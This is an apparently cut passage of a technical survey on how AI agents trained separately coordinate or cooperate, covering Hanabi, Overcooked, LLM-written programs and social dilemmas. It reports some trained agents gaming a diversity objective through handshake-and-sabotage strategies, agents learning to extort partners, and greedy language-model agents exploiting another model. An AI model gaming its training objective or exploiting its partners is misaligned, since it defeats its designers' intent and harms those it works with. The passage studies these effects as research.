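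*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) sets out the problem as a challenge to other researchers. It describes bystanders helping an injured cyclist in a foreign park. They share a goal, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and some have no common language. Rescue robots from different countries would be in a similar position at an earthquake site. To compare two candidate teammates, Stone and colleagues proposed taking a team that already does a task acceptably, removing one member at random and letting each candidate take the empty place in turn. The better teammate is the one with the higher total score over many tasks and teams. They expected some of the other members to be old programs that could no longer be changed, so the newcomer would have to do all the adapting.

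### Private codes in Hanabi

A Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, seeing the partner's hand but not their own. Together they try to lay out every colour in order from 1 to 5, earning one point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, or discards a card to recover a token. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. If a player plays a card out of order, the pair loses one of its three lives. Researchers usually count a game as zero if the pair loses all three.

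Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal content. Many people assume that any card a partner hints at is worth playing. Agents that train together invent codes that are much harder to guess. Some learned to say "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, although another colour would have worked just as well. Hu and colleagues found a pair of agents from separate training runs in which one hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card" and the other took that hint to mean "play your second card".

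Such clashes can ruin a game between two strong players. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) reports that agents Nolan Bard and colleagues trained in separate runs scored at least 20 points with their own training partners but no more than 5 with each other.

### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) simplified the video game Overcooked for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In their version, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and deliver it for 20 points. They repeat this as many times as they can, usually within 400 steps.

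The kitchen's layout determines how much the cooks depend on each other. In Coordination Ring, they share a loop around a central counter and meet head on unless they both walk in the same direction. In Counter Circuit, the fastest method is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it, but a cook who puts an onion down gains nothing if the partner never picks it up.

Carroll and colleagues asked why self-play had produced superhuman players of competitive games but might fail when partners share a goal. In a game of pure conflict, an agent that has prepared for a perfect opponent can only benefit from the opponent's mistakes. In a shared task, however, a partner's mistake harms both partners, and it does more harm if the agent was relying on perfect play.

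To test this, they recorded about 16 games between people on each layout and split the records in two. They used one half to train a model of human play for agents to practise with, and the other half to train a separate model that stood in for a human partner in the tests. Self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the stand-in human, they struggled to match a program that only imitated people, while agents that had practised with the first human model did much better. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker.

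The human stand-in's lack of skill as a cook explains only part of the self-play agents' drop in score. Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the stand-in, and that agent scored well above the self-play agents with the same partner.

### Shuffling the labels

Hu and colleagues' Other-Play attacks arbitrary codes by making them useless during training. It relies on the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and scores unchanged. Swapping red with blue throughout a game of Hanabi is one. Five colours can be relabelled in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, counting the one that changes nothing. Training then runs as follows:

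1. The designer lists the symmetries.
2. At the start of each practice game, the program draws a random relabelling for each player separately.
3. Each player sees the cards and gives hints through its own relabelling, so one player's "red" may reach the other as "green".
4. The players play for the common score, and the learning rule updates their policy as in ordinary self-play.

In the notation used for self-play scores earlier, Other-Play looks for the pair of policies that maximises

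E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy under the new labels. A rule like "red means play your newest card" now fails, because the partner sees a different colour in each game. The partner can still tell which of its cards share a colour, and number hints arrive unchanged, so the agents learn to rely on those.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to an existing self-play method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). They also tried an extra training task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable. Each row below gives the average over 12 agents, which differ in random seed and sometimes in network structure.

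| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, so a buyer who saw only those could not tell the worst row from the best. The prediction task alone helped more than Other-Play did, although it was not designed for play with strangers. Hu and colleagues think the task encouraged agents to act on the literal content of hints.

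Other-Play also doesn't prevent codes that treat all colours alike. One agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works when the colours are reshuffled.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In these games, they kept their points even if they lost all three lives. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Human error must explain some of the drop, but the Other-Play agent played with the same people. Cross-play between seeds had greatly overstated how well the self-play agent would play with strangers.

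### Training against a varied population

Instead of relabelling one partner, a developer can train an agent with many. Fictitious Co-Play gets its variety from different random starts and stages of training. More recent methods also reward the partners for being different:

1. Train a group of partners to play well, with a bonus for choosing different actions in the same situation.
2. Pair the main agent with each of them.
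3. Adjust the main agent to raise its total score across the whole group.
4. Test it with agents from outside the group.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* introduced one such method, ScaPT, in which the partners share most of one network to save memory. Without the bonus, the partners soon chose the same action almost every time. Training appeared to go smoothly, but the main agent did worse with partners it had not trained with. Raising the bonus to ten times its best setting made the partners worse at the game without making them more varied.

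Adding partners to the group helps only up to a point. In five-player Hanabi, ScaPT's score with agents trained by other methods rose from 6.18 with two partners in the group to 11.35 with five. It was 11.39 with eight and 9.10 with fifteen, although the drop from eight to fifteen is not much larger than the spread between runs.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create varied practice partners for Overcooked. Each partner loses points for coming near certain situations, so it has to find another way to finish the job. For example, a partner that loses points on one side of a ring-shaped kitchen has a reason to go round the other side. The main agent plays half its practice games with these partners and half with copies of itself. The table gives self-play scores first and cross-play scores second, averaged over ten runs.

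| Layout | Plain self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counter Circuit** | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
| **Cramped Room** | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |

Agents trained by plain self-play lose 95% of their score with partners they didn't train with in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone, but only about a quarter in Cramped Room. Fictitious Co-Play agents score almost as well with strangers as with their training partners, partly because they are mediocre with everyone. State blocking does best with strangers on all four layouts. Kang and colleagues tuned state blocking, their own method, for each environment and ran the other methods from their official code, which may have widened its lead.

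A population fails if it leaves out too many workable conventions. Kang and colleagues also tested four agents that must each go to a different destination, with 24 ways to assign the four destinations. Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 in self-play but 236 in cross-play, while state blocking scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play.

### Incompatible partners that learn to sabotage

A more direct way to get different conventions is to reward new partners for being incompatible with the old ones. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, describe a method called LIPO, which trains partner j to maximise

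(self-play score of j) − λ · (cross-play score of j with its most compatible partner in the group)

λ sets the weight given to incompatibility. If the first partner in Coordination Ring walks clockwise, a second can lower the cross-play score by walking anticlockwise. This is the kind of new convention the developer wants.

A cook can earn this reward more easily by sabotaging games with partners it doesn't recognize. Suppose it begins every game by stepping left and then right. If its partner does the same, as a copy of itself would, the two make soup as usual. Otherwise, the cook stands in front of the pot until time runs out. Its self-play score stays high and its cross-play score drops to zero, even though it may not have learned any way of cooking that the first partner doesn't know. Researchers call the opening moves a handshake and the blocking self-sabotage. A main agent that practises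 with such partners learns their opening moves but little about cooperation.

The game gives neither cook a reason to do this, since both lose by it. The only incentive comes from the second term of the training objective.

One remedy is mixed play, which a method called CoMeDi adds to the objective:

1. Begin a game in which the moves come at random from self-play or from cross-play.
2. At a random moment, switch to self-play for the rest of the game.
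3. Discard the part before the switch, and train the agent to score well in the part after it.

The agent now often has to continue from a situation that an unfamiliar partner helped create, but with a copy of itself as its new partner. If it responds to the missing handshake by sabotaging the game, it loses points. It can still earn the reward for incompatibility with a convention that really clashes with the others.

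In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Coordination Ring with four kinds of agent. They averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and CoMeDi was the only agent with which they averaged more. The participants followed several conventions, so an agent fitted to one typical human would have suited only some of them.

Mixed play requires many extra practice games. Loo and colleagues avoided most of these games by training a model to predict how the kitchen will change after each action. They took situations that arose between incompatible partners and used the model to simulate how two copies of one agent would continue. This prevented sabotage about as well as mixed play did.

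However, agents can sabotage strangers without recognising them. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a game with a single observation, so agents cannot use a handshake to identify a stranger. They can still choose actions that are slightly worse with their own partner and much worse with everyone else, and earlier remedies fail to stop them. The paper's method allows an agent to become less compatible with others only where this improves its play with its own partner.

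### Partners trained by a different method

Most scores so far come from partners trained by the same method. The table compares such scores in two-player Hanabi to those the ScaPT study recorded with its 40 ordinary self-play agents.

| Training method | With other runs of the same method | With the 40 self-play agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
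| Off-belief learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. A hint then conveys only its literal content, so agents from separate training runs interpret it in nearly the same way. These agents play together almost perfectly, but with partners that use private codes their score falls to 3.80, below that of plain self-play.

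The ScaPT paper concludes that off-belief learning cannot really coordinate with strangers. That seems too harsh, because the method was meant for partners who have also prepared for strangers, and it does best of all with those partners. The low score is still the relevant one if an operator's other supplier hasn't prepared this way. The two population methods lost about a quarter of their score with the 40 agents, which makes them a safer choice in a mixed market, though 16 points out of 25 is well short of good play. In Overcooked, Kang and colleagues report that state blocking also did best with partners trained by other methods.

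Language models can attempt these games without any training on them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Hanabi, the best methods designed for playing with strangers score above 24 points, experienced people score above 20, and the strongest language-model agents score about 15. The language-model agents had help from software that worked out what each hint implied, and they kept their points after losing all three lives, so the real difference is larger.

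### Programs that language models write from the same text

Hayler and colleagues gave five language models from different companies a written description of a game and asked each for a Python program that could play every role in it. They told each model that its program would have to play with others written separately, and asked it to optimise for that. Each model wrote six programs per game. The researchers then paired the programs, with one playing the first role and another the second, for 100 games per pairing. Nobody trained the programs or let them practise together.

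Cat & Dog is the simplest of the games. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. If he is right the two share 10 points, and if he is wrong they lose 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off for free, or give up 5 points to remove the wall and let Bob see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a point or less.

The two programs earn 10 every time if they agree on whether "on" means "cat" or "dog", and lose 10 every time if they disagree. If a fraction q of possible partners interpret the light as Alice does, signalling earns 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. Signalling is therefore better only if q is above three quarters, and a program that knows nothing about its partner has no reason to put q above one half.

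Hayler and colleagues also repeated the experiment after adding a short set of shared principles to the instructions. Under these principles, the model should avoid any signal whose meaning could be swapped for an equivalent one and any division of roles that could just as well be reversed. The table shows averages over the five models, with the scores under these principles in the last column.

| Game | Safe option | Self-play | Same model, separate runs | Different models | Different models with shared principles |
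|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Ten-round signalling | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 | 36.23 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 7.10 |
| Narrow Tunnel | none | −11.47 | −24.20 | −21.83 | −15.96 |

In Cat & Dog, the programs usually chose the light. Many matched the words in alphabetical or some other customary order, so some paired "cat" with "on", while others treated "off" as 0 and paired "cat" with that. The animals' alphabetical order is reversed in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Gemini 3 Pro's programs all used the same code, so they scored 10 with one another but −1.63 with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5's programs scored 9.17 in self-play and −7.50 across separate runs, though the second figure comes from only three pairs of programs.

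With the shared principles, most programs now removed the wall, so the share of failed games in pairs from different models fell from 51% to 1%.

The principles lowered scores in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, a signalling game with two equally good codes. Without them, nearly all the programs settled on the same alphabetical code and earned more than the 8 points available from playing safe. When the programs were instructed to distrust that code, their average fell to 7.10. Words can help unfamiliar partners coordinate in a way that the relabelled symbols of Other-Play cannot, but a program cannot reliably tell when its partner will interpret them the same way.

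The principles can also stop partners from developing a code when they have time to do so. The ten-round signalling game gives them that time, and two copies of GPT-5.2 that chose their moves directly, instead of writing programs, averaged 82.71 without the principles. With the principles, they took the safe option every round and scored 50. Hayler and colleagues prefer this caution to a code that fails completely, which is reasonable if a clash does serious damage.

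Caution doesn't help in Narrow Tunnel, where two players have to swap ends through a passage that fits one at a time. One player has to go first, and any rule for choosing which would work just as well in reverse. The improvement in the table is within the uncertainty of the averages. Hayler and colleagues compare the game to a video of two Waymo cars, each hesitating at a narrow gap to let the other through. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports related tests on copies of the same model. Several small models did well when the copies had to choose the same action but very badly when they had to choose different ones. Two stronger models managed both.

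More capable models are not reliably better at Cat & Dog. When Hayler and colleagues had newer models play Alice directly, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in 6% to 11% of trials, compared with about 75% for the older GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at the lowest reasoning setting, but did so in 74% of trials at the highest. With the shared principles, all 16 pairings of four models from different companies scored exactly 5.

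### How close such a text comes to a technical standard

The game description is the part of the experiment most like an interface specification. It lists the available signals and the value of each outcome, and all the programs worked from the same text. It doesn't define what the light means, and about half the games between different models failed at that point. The shared principles are more like a design guideline, which a developer can follow in cases the specification doesn't cover.

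As in the pump example, a published standard could solve this problem with one line. If that line defined "on" as "cat", every pair that followed it would earn 10, while the principles can guarantee only 5. The experiment therefore understates what a standard can achieve on the points it covers, and is more informative about the points the standard leaves open.

The experiment was also easier than real industry conditions in one respect, because all the programs shared a goal and none stood to gain from a self-serving reading of the text. Even so, programs written with the principles in view often mishandled unusual situations. Checking the instructions alone would not reveal these faults, so a standards body would have to run the finished products against each other, as Hayler and colleagues did.

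## Adapting to a stranger in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game

When two Hanabi players misread each other, both lose points, so neither has a reason to insist on its own signaling conventions. Controllers owned by different parties often share some goals but conflict on others. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Julian Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately on games with this mix of goals and then paired them. The agents mostly cooperated with strangers when the game had one obvious cooperative outcome, but often failed to when it had several and they had learned different ideas of fairness.

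### Two fair outcomes in one game

In the simplest of these bargaining problems, two players each choose B or S (for Bach or Stravinsky), and both get nothing unless their choices match. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The row player prefers B and the column player prefers S, but each would rather give way than clash. A designer can choose between the two outcomes with a welfare function, which combines both players' payoffs into a single score. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs, so B scores higher, 5 to 4. The egalitarian function counts only the worse-off player's payoff, so S scores higher, 2 to 1. A third function, named after John Nash, multiplies the payoffs, so B and S tie at 4. The best plan under this function is to choose between them by tossing a coin that both players can see, which gives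 the players average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5.

All three functions are impartial: the score stays the same if the players swap names. Two developers can therefore clash even if neither favors its own player. If the row player's developer trains to maximize the total payoff and the column player's developer trains to maximize the worse-off player's payoff, one agent plays B, the other plays S, and both earn 0. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

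The problem is easier when the players' positions are interchangeable. If the payoffs are (3, 2) for B and (2, 3) for S, choosing between them with a shared coin toss gives each player 2.5 on average, and every impartial welfare function ranks this highest. The pump owners who both want morning water could alternate days. Impartiality also rules out some demands. If the choice is between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player prefers the latter, but no impartial welfare function ranks it higher.

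### Four games and two learning methods

Stastny and colleagues used a repeated version of this matrix game and three other games.

| Game | Can a player gain by defecting? | Is there more than one fair outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated matrix game | No | Yes |
| Bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a small grid picking up coins of both colours. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. The players do best together if each takes only its own colour, but each can gain points by also taking the other's coins.

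In the bargaining version, a cooperation coin and a disagreement coin appear at once. The players can collect the cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and one of them gains more from it. Only the player of the matching colour can take the disagreement coin. The pair earns the highest total by always taking the cooperation coin. A rule that also accounts for equality would let the player who gains less sometimes take a disagreement coin.

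One of the two learning methods is approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which comes from Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. It extends tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, to games where no single move counts as cooperating:

1. During training, the agent learns a cooperative policy, which maximises the two players' total reward, and a selfish one.
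2. During play, it starts with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's moves, it estimates what the partner gained by departing from that policy: D = Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, a\*). Here a is the partner's actual move, a\* is the move the cooperative policy would have chosen, and Q₂ is the partner's expected reward if both cooperate from then on.
3. It adds up these gains in a running debit.
4. If the debit passes a threshold, it plays selfishly for long enough to cost the partner more than the partner gained, then returns to cooperation.

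Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that all cooperative policies split the gains in the same way. Stastny and colleagues dropped this assumption and let the cooperative policy maximise any chosen welfare function. They used the utilitarian function and one that subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards. They also made the punishment harsher by using a policy that minimises the partner's reward.

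The other method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent assumes its partner is about to take a learning step, and adjusts its own policy to do well after that step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies' parameters and Δθ₂ is the partner's expected step, the agent maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this leads to behaviour like tit-for-tat. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, so the researchers sorted the trained agents by the welfare function their results came closest to maximising.

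They then scored each pair of agents on each welfare function w in use:

score = [ w(pair) − w(failed cooperation) ] / [ w(best possible) − w(failed cooperation) ]

Each pair kept its highest score across the functions, so it could score 1 by doing as well as possible on any one of them, even if one player would have preferred another.

### Which cooperation survived separate training

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents shared a welfare function and sharply when they didn't. In the matrix bargaining game, the two LOLA agents in a run learned to choose the same option, but some runs settled on B and others on S.

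In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation probably survived because the LOLA agents could hardly develop private codes. They could remember only the previous round, in which each player had made one of two moves, so they could not learn a long opening sequence that only a training partner would recognise.

The Coin Game allows many more moves than the Prisoner's Dilemma. But these tit-for-tat agents judge a partner by what it gained, so a partner can take an unfamiliar route to its own coin without adding to the debit. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared these agents with a stricter strategy, Grim, which defects permanently after any move that its own cooperative policy would not have made. The table shows average results in the Coin Game.

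| Strategy | Reward with its own kind | Change in reward against a defector, compared with defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Grim did almost exactly as badly as permanent defection because harmless differences in movement triggered it. Approximate tit-for-tat was the only strategy that made cooperation worthwhile for its partner.

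The experiments by Stastny and colleagues were more controlled than a real market. In the matrix game, some agents trained for the highest total reward settled on S instead, and the researchers discarded them. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents were close to egalitarian, and those labelled utilitarian differed so little that mixing the groups caused hardly any extra loss. The evidence for a sharp fall therefore comes mainly from the other combinations of game and method. Each agent also fully knew its partner's rewards, information that rival firms would rarely share.

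### When a different idea of fairness looks like cheating

Suppose the red player gains more than blue from the cooperation coin, and red's developer trained it to maximize the players' combined reward. Blue's developer trained it to reduce inequality, so blue sometimes takes a disagreement coin to catch up. Red calculates that blue gained by leaving the cooperation coin and adds the gain to blue's debit. When the debit grows large enough, red punishes blue, although blue was following an impartial rule. Stastny and colleagues observed this kind of mistaken punishment in the bargaining Coin Game.

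The table shows their scores for tit-for-tat agents in this game. Rows show the welfare function of the agent in the first role, and columns show the welfare function of its partner in the second role. "Either" marks agents that can switch between the two functions.

| | Highest total | Less inequality | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
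| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two ideas of fairness scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when the players swapped them. Stastny and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it probably depends on who has a claim to compensation. If the player who gains less wants only the highest total, it never takes the extra coins that its partner might punish. An engineer who tested two products in only one arrangement could conclude that they work well together, then see them fail when they swap places.

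In the matrix game, the agents do not punish disagreement. A player that chooses S while its partner chooses B gains nothing, so no debit builds up. The agents keep choosing different actions because their policies include no response to this kind of disagreement.

### Agents that switch between fairness rules

The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, one that can follow different norms in different circumstances. Stastny and colleagues gave their tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one:

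1. The agent starts with one function from the set.
2. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its set.
3. If the partner is defecting instead, the agent punishes it as before.

The pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when the second agent could switch and 0.91 when the first could. In the matrix game, coordination failed only if the two agents' sets had no function in common.

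Flexibility also leaves an agent open to exploitation. If one agent accepts either function and its partner accepts only the one with less inequality, they will end up using the partner's choice. Choosing between a flexible and a stubborn product is therefore itself a game. The table below uses the payoffs of the matrix game. Stubborn products always play their owner's preferred choice. Two flexible products redraw at random until they match, so they are equally likely to settle on B or S. The table ignores the first few clashes.

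| | Column flexible | Column stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **Row flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Row stubborn** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each developer does best by selling a stubborn product if the rival's is flexible, and both do worst if both products are stubborn. Stastny and colleagues point out that the fear of a clash gives developers a reason to make their products flexible. That reason weakens if they expect the other side to give way.

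Better communication between the products would not remove the problem. Suppose the row product is designed for an equilibrium in which both play B, and the column product for one in which both play S. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. The row product can't earn more than 2 against the column product, because otherwise a row player in the S equilibrium would gain by switching to the row product's policy. By the same reasoning, the column product can't earn more than 1. The pair gets at most 2 and 1, while matched products get 4 and 1 in B or 2 and 2 in S. Stastny and colleagues derive a general limit of this kind and conclude that a policy has to become exploitable to do better. The products can also do much worse than this limit if each permanently punishes any departure from its own norm, because they end up punishing each other.

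Strangers can also avoid a clash by following a simple norm that both are likely to guess, such as an equal split. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied language models that negotiated over shared resources for projects with different needs. Both agents asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds. These equal splits often ignored what each side needed, and nearly half coincided with a worse outcome than the pair could have reached. The rate of equal splits varied by model, from 10.7% of rounds for GPT-5 Mini to 15.9% for Sonnet 4.5.

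### Learning to cooperate in a mixed pool

Stastny and colleagues wrote the acceptable norms into their flexible agents by hand. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, instead let agents learn to adapt to whoever they faced. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner gets −1.

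Each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies. A fixed strategy sets the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The learners were not told whom they faced and had to infer it from the moves so far in the game, which a small recurrent neural network processed.

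Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method, makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Predictive policy improvement, which they introduced, trains a network to predict both players' moves and rewards. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours whichever move leads to more reward. With both algorithms, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

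Two ablations, meaning repeats of the experiment with one part removed or changed, both ended in mutual defection:

- **No fixed strategies.** Each agent trained only against one other learner.
- **Known partners.** Each agent received the fixed strategy's probabilities at the start of the game, or a signal that it was facing another learner.

The first ablation resembles the usual experiment with co-trained independent learners. Its prediction of conflict depended on who the agents trained with, since the same algorithms led to cooperation when the agents also trained with a varied pool of partners.

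The second result is more surprising, because the agents did worse with more information. Weis and colleagues explain that an agent that knows its partner from the start doesn't need to learn to adapt during a game. It can learn one way to play against each fixed strategy and another against learners. Varied partners helped agents cope with more conventions in games with a common reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they seem to have helped by making it possible for a partner to influence each agent's behaviour.

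### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

To test this explanation, Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps.

The agent first trained only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy within a single game and switch to the best reply. For example, if the partner's moves don't depend on the agent's own, the best reply is to defect.

**Extortion.** The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner while keeping the larger share of the gains. As an invented example, suppose an extorter cooperates three times in four after its partner cooperates and always defects after its partner defects. A partner that always defects soon earns 0 a round. One that always cooperates earns ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.5, while the extorter earns ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.25. The partner's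 best reply is to cooperate and accept the smaller share. A partner that never adjusted would be harder to extort, because it wouldn't respond to the incentive to cooperate.

In the experiment, the A2C extorter earned about 1.25 and the one using predictive policy improvement earned about 0.9. The second figure is below the 1 from mutual cooperation but well above the 0 from mutual defection. Weis and colleagues suspect that the A2C agent had found a complicated way to exploit its particular partner. If so, it might do worse against a stranger.

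**Cooperation.** Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other. Two copies of the invented strategy would soon fall into mutual defection, since neither cooperates after a defection. But each faces a partner that rewards cooperation, so each would earn more by cooperating more often. If both learn this, they move towards full cooperation, which earns each of them 1 per round. The agents in the experiment did become more cooperative, both within games and over training. With A2C, some runs later fell back into defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

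In the mixed pool, these effects occur together. The fixed strategies keep the agents adaptable, which gives each learner a reason to extort the other, and their pressure on each other leads to cooperation.

Weis and colleagues took this account from Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Its experiments used learning-aware agents, which observe a partner over many games and account for how it learns. These agents extorted independent (or "naive") learners. Groups that mixed the two kinds learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents ended up defecting. In a two-player version of Clean Up, learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods.

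Meulemans and colleagues also found that mutual extortion doesn't always turn into cooperation. LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few of their partner's learning steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, they tried to extort each other and both earned little. Each agent was then planning for a naive learner that had become very different from its actual partner.

### Would agents from separate runs cooperate?

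Weis and colleagues tested their trained agents against fixed strategies and did not match learners from separate runs. The two extorters that learned to cooperate did so by training together, so the cooperation between learners is a self-play result, although the agents did practise with strangers.

Cooperation may well carry over to a stranger in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The game has only one cooperative outcome, and the LOLA agents of Stastny and colleagues cooperated across runs in it. The mixed-pool agents had also met a wide range of fixed strategies, so they should have some way to respond to an unfamiliar opening.

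However, these agents have a much longer memory than the LOLA agents, so they could develop more habits that only a training partner would recognise. Partway through training, the learners tried to extort their partner at the start of a game. They mostly defected once they identified it as a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat. If a learner from another run opened differently, they might mistake it for such a strategy and defect. Pricing programs that sustain high prices by punishing price cuts might likewise misread a new rival.

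The missing test is to pair agents from different training runs. Weis and colleagues completed ten runs, enough for 90 such pairings with no further training. If those pairs cooperated, rival developers could agree on a training method and keep their designs private. Otherwise, an operator could not count on two suppliers' controllers to cooperate, even if both suppliers had used the mixed-pool method.

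### Strangers that look for weaknesses

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) tested trained Coin Game agents more widely. It trained ten agents with each of three methods and placed them all in a league with fixed strategies. Agents trained with the paper's own method earned an average of 0.3 when paired with each other, close to the 0.35 of full cooperation, and lost only 0.05 against a player that always defected. The paper also notes that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, long stretches of unbroken cooperation in training made agents less likely to retaliate. Prosocial agents in Melting Pot had a similar weakness.

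Agents trained by an older method in the league, POLA, lost only 0.03 against the constant defector. A stranger that always defects is a weak test, because it does not adjust to the agent it faces. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) tested POLA agents against a planning program that simulated many possible continuations to find the most profitable reply. The planner earned more by exploiting the agents than it would have by cooperating fully. When the researchers trained agents against an opponent that approximated the best reply, the planner did best by cooperating with them.

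Advantage Alignment, a method introduced by Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, produces similar reciprocity with a simpler calculation. A player's advantage at some moment is how much better its move was than its average move in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses

own advantage + β · (sum of own past advantages) · (partner's advantage)

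with more weight on recent moments in the sum, and with β setting the strength of the extra term. If the game has been going well for the agent, the extra term reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has been going badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The calculation needs the partner's rewards during training but not afterwards, so a developer would have to know what the other side wants without needing to see its design.

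*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied both kinds of training to language models. Several open models started out fairly cooperative in three social dilemmas but became greedy under ordinary reinforcement learning. Such greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, when it ran at low reasoning effort. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated, but stopped when a partner didn't cooperate. Even when one of these agents was frozen, a new agent trained against it learned to cooperate with it rather than exploit it.

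This kind of conflict can arise without joint training. Piche and colleagues mention web crawlers that were collecting training data for language models from small code-hosting sites. Each crawler gained by downloading more, but together they sent so many requests that some of the sites went down.

### Exploitation before and after deployment

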